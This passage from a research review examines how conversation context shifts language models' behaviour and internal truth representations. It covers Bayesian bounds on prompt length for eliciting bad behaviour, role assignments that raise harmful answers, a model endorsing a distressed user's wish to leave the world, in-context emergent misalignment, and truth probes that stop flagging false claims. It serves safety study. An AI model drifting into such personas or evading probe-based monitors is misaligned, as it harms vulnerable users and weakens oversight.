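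Ill-behaved text is more probable under the ill-behaved component, so reading it shifts the odds towards that component. Let *D* be the least that a sentence of such text adds to the log odds on average. When *w* is small, the log odds start near −log(1/*w*), and the ill-behaved component takes over after about log(1/*w*) / *D* sentences. Bigelow and colleagues' formula gives the same answer, −*b*/γ, when returns don't diminish. The theorem asks for a slightly longer prompt, to guarantee that the model's behaviour comes within ε of the ill-behaved component's:

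length = [log(1/*w*) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / *D*

Making the ill-behaved component rarer helps little, because *w* appears only inside a logarithm. If *D* is 20, as Wolf and colleagues estimated for one behaviour, making the component a million times rarer lengthens the required prompt by less than one sentence.

Wolf and colleagues tested the argument on Llama 2 13B chat. The model's real components are unknown, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. They estimated the crossover at about three sentences, close to the length at which the original model's behaviour deteriorated. A protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. *D* was about five times smaller in the model without post-training. They suggest that post-training might make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour,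 which would partly undo the benefit.

A model is harder to steer into bad behaviour through a conversation than through a single prompt because its own replies are also evidence. A refusal in the first turn favours the well-behaved component, and the user then has to outweigh it, so the model's sensitivity to context makes it safer in this case. With Wolf and colleagues' estimated values, their bound allows for about one and a half sentences of bad text for every sentence of good reply.

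Some behaviours have a non-zero probability but cannot be made more likely by any prompt, although the argument is often summarised as saying that a prompt can elicit any such behaviour. For example, if a model is rude in 1% of its sentences at random, whatever came before, no prompt can make it ruder. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved after every prompt, and that further text keeps distinguishing it from the well-behaved one. A language model gives almost every string of words some probability, so the result depends mainly on these assumptions.

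It is uncertain how often the theorem's assumptions hold. The experiment doesn't settle this, because fine-tuning may have created a more consistent bad character than the original model contained. But the randomly rude model is safe only because it ignores its context, so it couldn't learn to be more polite either. Real models readily take up roles and styles, which makes the assumptions plausible for many behaviours. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely an ordinary conversation is to supply the necessary text.

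### Do models update as Bayes' theorem requires?

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' probabilities are consistent with the theorem. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker likes "social observers". The researchers compared the probability the model assigned to this evidence for an Austen reader with the probability it assigned for a Shakespeare reader. Under Bayes' theorem, this ratio determines how far the evidence should shift the odds between the two authors.

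Across ten models, the correlation between the required and actual changes ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and was usually higher for larger models. But on average, each model changed by only 30% to 48% of the required amount. The models had no post-training and at most about 15 billion parameters. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall is related to the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names, so it may be partly caused by the method.

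Other studies found departures from Bayes' theorem that matter more for long conversations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' updates about an opponent's strategy became less consistent with the theorem as a game went on. The order of evidence can matter too, although it shouldn't when the pieces of evidence are independent. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same evidence at different points among neutral text, and several models changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first.

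In the most detailed test, *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open models either a written-out record of coin tosses or a summary of the totals. It then added new tosses and measured how far the prediction moved, which shows how many observations the model's earlier belief was worth. For an ideal observer with no initial view about the coin, the chance of heads after *k* heads in *n* tosses is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The record and the summary contain the same evidence, so 64 tosses should count as 64 observations in either form.

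The models treated 64 tosses as if there had been between 20 and 53 when the tosses were written out, and between 9 and 151 when they were summarised. Models with 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than those with 8 billion. These errors can change an estimate considerably. If 48 of the first 64 tosses are heads but only 4 of the next 16 are, an ideal observer's estimate of the chance of heads falls from 74% to 65%. If the first 64 tosses counted as only 9, the estimate would fall to about 44%, and if they counted as 151, it would fall to about 70%.

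This matters when chat software summarises older turns. A summary could make the model too quick to abandon what the user established earlier, or too slow to accept a correction. Li and colleagues found no fixed adjustment that would correct both errors.

Reasoning helped, however. When three of the models wrote out the counts and added them up before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64 with both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. This is more promising than making a model less responsive overall, because better counting should help it resist drift from weak evidence and still adapt to strong evidence. So far the result covers only coin tosses, where the right weight is known, and when a model miscounted, the error carried into its answer.

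Li and colleagues think that models re-estimate the amount of evidence behind a belief from the text each time rather than storing it. Their steering results fit this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, steering the activations once changed the prediction, but 16 new tosses removed most of the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. The effect lasted in Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture. Continuous steering added a constant to the log odds that evidence did not remove, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts.

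Training can also bring a model closer to Bayesian behaviour. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. The original Gemma-2 9B matched an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as chance. Training on the user's true choices raised the match rate to 69%, and training to imitate the ideal assistant raised it to 84%. Probes could read beliefs about the user's preferences from the activations of the Bayesian-trained model, but changing these beliefs only partly changed its recommendations. A model's behaviour can therefore be more Bayesian than its internal computation would suggest.

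### Implicit gradient descent

A rival account compares in-context learning to ordinary training, in which gradient descent measures a network's error on examples and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce that error. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does something equivalent as it reads examples, but by changing its activations while its weights stay fixed.

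Suppose the task is to multiply by an unknown number *u*, and the context contains the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. Starting from *u* = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives:

*u* = η × (1×2 + 2×4) = 10η

If η is 0.2, then *u* is 2 and the prediction for 3 is 6. The same prediction can also be written as a sum of the earlier answers, each multiplied by its input's similarity to the new one (here, the product of the two inputs):

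0.2 × [2 × (1×3) + 4 × (2×3)] = 6

Attention can compute sums of this kind, so a layer of simplified attention can carry out a step of gradient descent. The 2022 paper presents evidence that transformers trained on simple regression problems do this. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method that also accounts for the curvature of the error.

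*Learning without training* (2025) takes the idea beyond regression. Let **a**₀ be the output of an attention layer without some piece of context and **a** its output with it. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*, adding the context has the same effect as keeping **a**₀ and changing the weights by:

Δ*W* = *W*(**a** − **a**₀)**a**₀ᵀ / |**a**₀|²

This change is only another way to describe what the context did, and the model never computes it. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to more realistic networks but tested it only on linear regression. Because the equation holds for any effect of context on **a**, it describes adaptation and drift equally well and can't be used to distinguish them.

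The gradient descent and Bayesian accounts may both be right. Bayes' rule specifies which predictions are best, and gradient descent is a procedure that could approximate them. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that simplified transformers can carry out steps of gradient descent and sometimes come close to the best Bayesian predictions on linear tasks.

Both accounts also imply a similar trade-off. In the regression example, the step size η acts much like γ, since lowering it weakens the influence of every example. An example's influence also depends on its similarity to the new question, so a false example would affect the answer as much as an equally similar true one.

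## Changes in what the model represents as true

Context can reorganise a model's internal representations as well as change its answers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long list of words by stepping repeatedly from one word to a neighbouring one, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the list. To continue the list correctly, the model has to name a neighbour of the last word, and what it learned in training about apples or birds doesn't help.

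As the list grew, the model's activations for the words rearranged themselves. By 1,400 words, a two-dimensional plot of the average activation for each word looked like the hidden grid. Park and colleagues measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

*E* = sum over neighbouring words *i* and *j* of |**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ|²

Here **h**ᵢ is the average activation for word *i*, so the energy falls as the activations of neighbours move closer together. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which suggests that the layout formed before the model used it.

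Copying would also produce some valid continuations, since an induction head can repeat a step that appeared earlier in the list. But the accuracy curve did not match what copying alone would produce. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed steps from two different layouts and found both layouts in the activations at once. They think the model infers structure and copies earlier steps in parallel.

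The old arrangement sometimes remains alongside the new one. When Park and colleagues used the days of the week in a scrambled order, the two directions in which the model's activations varied most showed the ordinary weekly cycle, and the next two showed the scrambled one. Given enough context, the model followed the scrambled order anyway.

A model also does not always use what it has represented. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found similar grids in four open models. The models continued the list well when it was part of their own unfinished reply but struggled when it was in the user's message, although the grid in their activations was just as clear. On a task that required a rule such as "move two steps down the grid", the best accuracy was about 40%, while some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each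 word's coordinates.

### A probe for factuality

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a conversation can reorganise how a model represents the distinction between true and false. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They prepared yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the right answer, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "yes". They added each question to a conversation twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the activations at the answer to see how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given.

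They trained their first probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with no earlier conversation. In a simple test, a user announced that it was "opposite day", when the model should give the opposite of the real answer, and two examples followed. The probe then scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones, and the model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as the game required. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the assistant was supposed to give, which is normally also the true one.

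To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the general questions. Its direction had to score true answers higher, whichever answer the game required. The results below come from this more robust probe unless stated otherwise.

They summarised its scores as a margin:

margin = sum over questions of [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

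φ is the probe's score for an answer, which is positive when the probe classifies the answer as factual. Two invented questions show how the margin can change sign during a conversation that promotes chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions.

| Question and right answer | Before: φ(right), φ(wrong) | Difference | After: φ(right), φ(wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do chakras show up on an X-ray? (No) | 2, −3 | 5 | −1, 2 | −3 |
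| Is the heart chakra a spiritual idea and not an organ? (Yes) | 1, −2 | 3 | 0, 1 | −1 |
| Margin | | 8 | | −4 |

A negative margin means the probe now ranks wrong answers above right ones overall. Because the margin uses differences, it would not change if every score fell by the same amount. It is also a sum, so opposite results on different questions can cancel out. If only the first question had flipped, the two differences would be −3 and 3, and the margin would be zero.

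### What flipped and what held

Lampinen and colleagues used two main conversations. One was a published exchange about an AI model's consciousness. In the other, an AI model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed the text as if the assistant's lines were Gemma's own.

By the end of each conversation, the margin for questions on its topic had turned negative, while the margin for general facts was roughly unchanged. The effect appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality reliably, so it did not depend on a lucky choice of layer. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

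| Questions | Right with no earlier conversation | Right after consciousness conversation | Right after chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so 0% means Gemma had reversed its answers and was not just confused. The chakra result is also easier to interpret than a result about model consciousness, because people disagree about whether a language model could be conscious.

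Questions about the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model, were meant to be independent of the conversation. Yet accuracy on them fell by more than a quarter after Gemma had apparently called itself a god. A fact that is general in one conversation can be part of the topic in another. (In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), steering Gemma 2 27B away from its usual persona also made it evasive about being a language model.)

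When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible, the representations flipped in much the same way. So having the misleading replies in the transcript is enough to cause the flip, even if a person or another model wrote them.

In a scripted debate, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the representations. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

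The researchers also added a final turn to the chakra conversation, in which the user told the model it was being evaluated and asked it to review its replies. The model then criticised them. The margin for chakra questions moved much of the way back but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

Flips were strongest in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and somewhat weaker in the 12-billion one, while the 4-billion model hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from size itself or from the smallest model's poorer use of long text. Kukreja and colleagues found that larger models were better at resisting false statements in their context. Both results could hold if larger models resist isolated false statements but not claims they have apparently made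 themselves.

The evidence is still narrow. The study covers few conversations because each needed its own set of questions, and the percentages for consciousness are consistent with a set of only 22 questions. The findings only partly replicated outside the Gemma family. Qwen3 14B showed the flip on opposite day, but it answered just 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no earlier conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change. Only Gemma has shown the more worrying result, in which a conversation reverses the representation of its own topic.

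### A role or a belief?

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role, so its representations fit whichever character is speaking while what it knows stays the same. Alternatively, the conversation may change something more like the model's beliefs.

The debate is the best evidence for role-play, since a belief would not normally reverse with every message. The stories also support this reading, because a lot of text about a strange idea has little effect when the model is only narrating. The replayed conversations are less decisive than Lampinen and colleagues suggest, because a model that formed beliefs from whatever it read would also respond to a replayed transcript. The incomplete recovery after the correction fits either reading, since one turn of criticism might not end a role that many earlier turns had established.

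The two readings conflict less if the conversation serves as evidence about who is speaking, as in the Bayesian account, because the model would then represent as true whatever that speaker would consider true. The readings still differ in the later behavior they imply, since a role should end when the conversation supplies a different one, while a changed belief should survive a challenge and affect the model's reasoning about other things.

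Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ran tests of this kind on Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model role-play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and tested claims the characters would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They scaled their truth probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

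| | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to speak as the character | 0.05 | 14.2% |
| Trained more deeply on the character's values and outlook | 0.124 | 62.3% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad data, such as bad medical advice. The emergent misalignment row uses different false claims from the other rows, and its rise of 0.28 is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities. The challenge was "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model with ordinary character fine-tuning defended 64.9% of the true claims its character would have accepted, so it was not giving way to every challenge. It often withdrew a false claim while staying in character.

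Prompts alone also changed the representation little, although they made the model identify as its character every time. They lowered the probe scores of all kinds of statements, but slightly less for the character's own false beliefs than for the rest. These results support the idea that a model can play a role without a deep change in what it represents as true. They also make the flips in Gemma harder to explain. Sturgeon and colleagues used a different model and gave it a character directly, while the character in the chakra conversation developed over several turns. It is unclear which difference matters.

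The probe may be part of the explanation. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling an ally the value of a secret bit and telling a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies cannot distinguish the true value from the required answer, because the two always match in those conversations. On conversations with rivals, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so these still encoded the true value and the first probe had tracked something else.

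Opposite-day training removes this confusion but could leave another. On opposite day the assistant says false things as a game, while its character presumably still knows the truth. A probe could therefore learn to detect what the current speaker considers true. Such a probe would pass the opposite-day test, but its output would still flip if the speaker believed in chakras. The real facts might remain readable along another direction, as the ordinary week did alongside the scrambled one.

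Some evidence suggests that they can. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models system prompts for characters such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, then inserted either a true answer or the character's false one. On Gemma 3 27B, one earlier probe scored 0.201, meaning it mostly ranked the false answers as true. The researchers' own probe, trained on simple facts and on questions where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, averaged 0.900. It scored 0.999 for the astrologer but 0.693 for a wizard from Harry Potter.

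These were single-turn conversations, and von Klinski and colleagues leave longer ones to future work. Their training recipe resembles the opposite-day method, so their probe might also flip in the chakra conversation. Testing it there would help show whether Gemma stopped representing the facts or Lampinen and colleagues' probe stopped tracking them.

### What stable general facts imply for separability

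Gemma's representations of general facts stayed stable, which shows that the conversations did not ruin its overall ability to distinguish true from false. The changes were mostly confined to representations of the conversation's topic and the model's identity. This is encouraging for separability, because an intervention might be able to correct those representations without changing the rest.

However, stable general facts are not evidence of adaptation, since nothing in the conversations gave the model a reason to change them. A proper test would include something the model should learn. Suppose a user explains that their company's new phone is called Strawberry, and the conversation later turns to chakras. After a successful intervention, the model would again answer questions about chakras correctly, and would still answer "yes" when asked whether Strawberry is a phone.

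*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) makes a related distinction between factual correctness and faithfulness to a supplied text. A model that summarises a false article should report what the article says. Tying every representation to what the model learned in training would prevent some drift, but it could also make summaries less faithful and cause the model to lose information supplied in the conversation, such as what Strawberry is.

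The stories offer some support for the distinguishing-feature hypothesis, since they suggest that the model already treats text that is openly fiction differently from claims made in its own voice. Presenting doubtful text as fiction might therefore limit its influence. But the stories and conversations also differed in subject and in the model's part in them, which could explain some or all of the difference. The researchers didn't measure how well Gemma could use information from the stories, so it is unknown whether the model would still adapt to text presented this way.

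### Probes and steering in a long conversation

Suppose a developer uses a factuality probe to stop a conversation whenever the model asserts something it represents as false. The probe would work at the start of the chakra conversation. By the end, it would tend to miss false claims about chakras and might flag a correction. Testing the probe on general facts during the conversation would not reveal the problem, because it would still score those correctly.

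Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without using labelled answers. It was less reliable than their main probe. After a long conversation, it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

A probe can mislead in more ordinary conversations too. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to short factual questions, kept it fixed, and then had a user ask for the answer again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model got wrong both times. The score also rose when the model switched to a right answer, so it seemed to track whether the model would keep its answer rather than whether the answer was true. The pattern had some support in Llama-3-8B but did not hold up on new questions in four other models, so it may not be common.

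Retraining the probe for each context may not help. Jayabahu compared a fixed probe with retrained ones on 14 versions of a system prompt. For one version, both probes scored perfectly in conversations with allies, but in conversations with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. On a different task, where the model had to infer the secret bit, a fixed probe fell to 0.282 while retrained probes reached 1.000. To know which probe to trust, a developer needs labelled examples in which the truth differs from the expected answer, and these may not exist for a failure that nobody has seen.

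Another option would be to have a fresh copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation, check the model's claims. A fresh copy of Gemma answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly. But a fresh copy repeats mistakes the model would make anyway. In Tran's study, starting a new chat corrected none of 81 persistent errors. The copy would also lack legitimate information from the conversation, such as what Strawberry is, so it might reject true statements that depend on that information.

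Steering has a similar problem. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's internal representations, just before the answer, that predicted whether "yes" was correct. With no earlier conversation, steering along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely. The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation. Steering that works in one long conversation therefore may not work in another.

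This conflicts with Bigelow and colleagues' assumption that steering has the same effect in every context. For their formula to describe the chakra conversation, its steering term would have to change sign. The formula may work well for lists of examples that consistently fit one persona but fail when a conversation changes the effect of steering along a direction.

Even an accurate probe may be a poor tool for steering. Jayabahu used the direction that read the secret bit perfectly to steer the Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie, but at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful. Stronger steering did have a large effect on Qwen2.5-14B. It is also unknown whether the flipped representations in Gemma 3 27B cause its wrong answers. Lampinen and colleagues measured factuality after the "Yes" or "No" was in place, and their steering experiment used a different direction at an earlier position.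 Restoring the original factuality scores might therefore leave the model's answers unchanged.

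## Taking up the role a conversation implies

Nobody told Gemma to act as a spiritual guru in the chakra conversation. If the model was playing a role, as Lampinen and colleagues think, it must have picked the role up from the transcript.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this could happen, in effect applying the Bayesian account to characters. On this view, training and context both provide evidence about what the assistant is like, and the model writes what such a character would probably say next.

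Researchers made early chat assistants this way. They put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant at the start of the context, and a model without post-training continued in the same helpful manner. So taking up an implied role can be a very useful adaptation.

Marks and colleagues also use the idea to explain emergent misalignment. Training a model to slip security flaws into code often causes this misalignment, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code. In their explanation, the request makes the bad code a sign of an obedient character rather than a malicious one. If context works like training in this respect, the same harmful text should affect a model differently depending on what it implies about the assistant.

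### Building the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues developed a measure of how far a model has moved from its usual persona, which researchers need to study changes of role. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and prepared five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work.
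3. A second model judged how fully each answer took on the role. Lu and colleagues dropped the answers that didn't, then averaged the activations of the rest to get a vector for the role.
4. They collected answers to the same questions with no role assigned and averaged those activations too.

The axis is the default assistant's average activations minus the mean of the role vectors. A reply's position is how far its activations lie along this axis, so a high value means the model is close to its usual persona.

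Any two averages differ along some direction, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that the direction is important in the model. Lu and colleagues therefore also looked for the directions along which the role vectors varied most, without specifying which persona was the assistant. The largest ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from one end of this direction, but much nearer the middle of the next nine. The largest direction was also similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean identical). The roles in these models seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

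When asked to play a debugger and then asked for its name, Qwen normally gave its real one. When steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a villainous role.

However, the axis doesn't distinguish adaptation from drift. A low position means only that the model has moved away from its default persona, which also happens when it adopts the rougher, more ironic voice a novelist asked for.

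### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then tracked the three models through simulated conversations in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Another language model played the user. Each domain had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, and the models had no system prompt.

The models moved only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying within the assistant's normal range, but moved much further away in therapy-like and philosophical ones. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

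Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept a model near the assistant end. It moved away when users made emotional disclosures, asked for a particular authorial voice, as the novelist did, or demanded that it describe its inner experience. In Anthropic's example of such a demand, a user complains that the model is "still hedging" and performing a routine about its training.

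In one of the worst conversations, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. The model was cautious at first but later claimed a special relationship with the user. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea and missed the signs of an emergency.

### Does the movement build up?

Average positions fell over the course of the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, but a regression on about 15,000 user messages suggests that each reply's position depends mainly on the message it answers, rather than on small pushes that accumulate over turns. Lu and colleagues converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used it to predict the position of the next reply. The embedding explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had changed since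 the previous reply.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If each message had shifted the model from its previous position, the message's content should have predicted the change quite well, but it did not.

The 10% figure adds less to this argument than it seems to. Suppose that there is no build-up at all, and the position is some function *f* of the latest message plus random noise. The change since the previous reply is then:

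change = *f*(latest message) − *f*(previous message) + difference in noise

The latest message can't fully explain a change that also depends on the previous one. Let *R* be the share of variance in position that *f* explains, and let ρ be the correlation between the values of *f* for consecutive messages. If the noise is independent from turn to turn, the share of variance in the change that *f*(latest message) explains is:

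*R*(1 − ρ)² / [2*R*(1 − ρ) + 2(1 − *R*)]

With *R* = 0.65 and ρ = 0.55, this comes to 0.10. So a model with no memory of its earlier position would produce roughly the published result if consecutive messages were moderately similar.

The regression can't rule out build-up either, because user messages depend on the history. A user complains about continued hedging only after the model has hedged, and may declare an attachment only after several warm replies. The latest message therefore carries information about the whole conversation, and could predict the model's position well even if earlier turns had caused most of the change in it.

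One of Lu and colleagues' case studies gives more direct evidence that the movement can reverse. The user first told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and the model moved far from the assistant end and gave unethical advice. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's position returned to the normal range. After that, it refused to help with a fake passport about half the time, although it had consistently complied before. The original instruction was still in the context, so the ordinary requests had weakened the role without removing it.

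A better test holds the last message fixed and varies the history, as *ContextEcho* does. The study copied 57 real sessions, most of them coding, at several points and added the same kind of unrelated question to each copy, such as which programming language the model liked best. It then compared the answers with those the model gave after meaningless filler of the same length. A model that normally says it has no preferences might answer "Python" after a real session.

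The history did affect the models' behavior, so the last message didn't fully determine it. But the shift was already present a tenth of the way through the average session, and it shrank slightly afterwards. Among older Claude models examined more closely, Sonnet 4.5 had shifted by the first step, Sonnet 4.6 shifted between the fifth and the 25th, and Opus 4.1 didn't shift in 1,500 steps. Shuffled sessions and sessions about other work had about the same effect as the real history. This suggests that the models were responding to the kind of text they had read, and that its amount and order mattered little.

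These results depend heavily on which model does the scoring. On a scale from 0 to 3, Claude Sonnet 5's average shift ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 across five judge models, so even its direction is uncertain. Some other models shifted much more, by 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.47 for Qwen 3 32B, while GPT-6 barely shifted. The finding also may not apply to more serious drift, such as encouraging a delusion, because it comes from milder behaviour such as naming a favourite programming language.

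The Qwen result is puzzling because Lu and colleagues found that coding hardly moves the same model along the axis. *ContextEcho* tried steering Qwen back towards the assistant end at a single layer. Qwen's position recovered, but its answers became slightly less assistant-like. Steering at one layer may have been too crude, but the axis still seems to miss some of the changes in manner that a long coding session causes.

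Gradual movement is easier to find when two models talk to each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies started out much like other models' replies and gradually moved towards a style typical of that model. The same happened when both copies were told only to discuss the topic. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, more than they drew Haiku towards theirs.

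Ko and Geiping measured the wording of replies, not positions on the Assistant Axis, so the studies don't directly conflict. Each message in these debates also responds to everything before it, so small changes can build up between the two speakers even if each responds mainly to the latest message.

### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Leaving the default persona matters for safety only if the new persona behaves worse. Lu and colleagues tested whether it does, using two-turn conversations with Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The first turn assigned one of the 275 roles and asked a harmless question, and the second asked for something harmful, such as advice on a ransomware attack. They tried 440 harmful requests after each of 2,750 first turns.

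The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52 in size, so position accounted for 15–27% of the variance in harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the role made a large difference. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant end.

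An alarm based on the axis would therefore flag many dangerous conversations, but also a lot of harmless fiction. The correlation doesn't establish that distance causes harm, since a villainous role could produce both. The steering experiments and activation capping, which limits movement along the axis, are better evidence of a causal link.

### Narrow examples and broad misalignment

The prompt named the role in those two-turn conversations, but a handful of examples can also imply one. In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues found that showing a model examples of bad advice on a narrow subject in its context could make its answers to unrelated questions harmful too. This is emergent misalignment without any training. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to put the context first made the effect stronger (recounted in Liu,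 Wang and colleagues, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, 2026).

Researchers disagree about whether emergent misalignment is a change of persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad data and found several features linked to misaligned characters, including one for a "toxic persona". Marks and colleagues point out that this feature also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests the fine-tuning brought out a character the model had already learned.

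Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue for a simpler explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that a fine-tuned model gave more evil answers to questions that were closer to its training data, as measured in the original model's activations, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil answers. They also report that emergent misalignment has a fundamentally different effect from a change of persona. Both studies concern fine-tuning, so neither shows what happens when the bad examples are only in the context.

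### The same answers as examples or as documents

Afonin and colleagues' prompts exposed the model to harmful text and also laid that text out as a series of replies, with an empty space for the next one. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the harmful text from the effect of the layout.

Each prompt contained eight harmful answers from existing collections of risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. In one version, each answer followed the question that had prompted it, and the prompt ended with a new question. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word, without their questions, as extracts from documents for the model to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response was coherent and whether it was misaligned.

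| Subject of the harmful answers | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points |

The differences come from unrounded rates. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten separate sets of answers on each subject, and demonstrations did more harm every time. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning a few phrases of the language and getting to know people.

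Liu and colleagues removed every question that touched on money, health or danger, where reckless financial or sporting advice might be relevant, which left 35 of the 64. The rates barely changed, at 28.6% and 1.1% for finance. This is some evidence against applying Li and Dai's explanation to context, since answers on distant subjects were almost as bad. It isn't conclusive, because questions on different subjects can still be close together in a model's activations.

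People who didn't know which prompt had produced each answer found a similar gap. They judged 31.3% of sampled answers misaligned after the finance demonstrations and none after the finance documents.

### Asking a model to continue

The two prompts differed in layout as well as purpose. To find out which difference mattered, Liu and colleagues presented one set of eight finance answers in several other ways.

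| How the harmful answers appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers, introduced as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, introduced as case reports | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue the pattern | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue the pattern | 68.0% |

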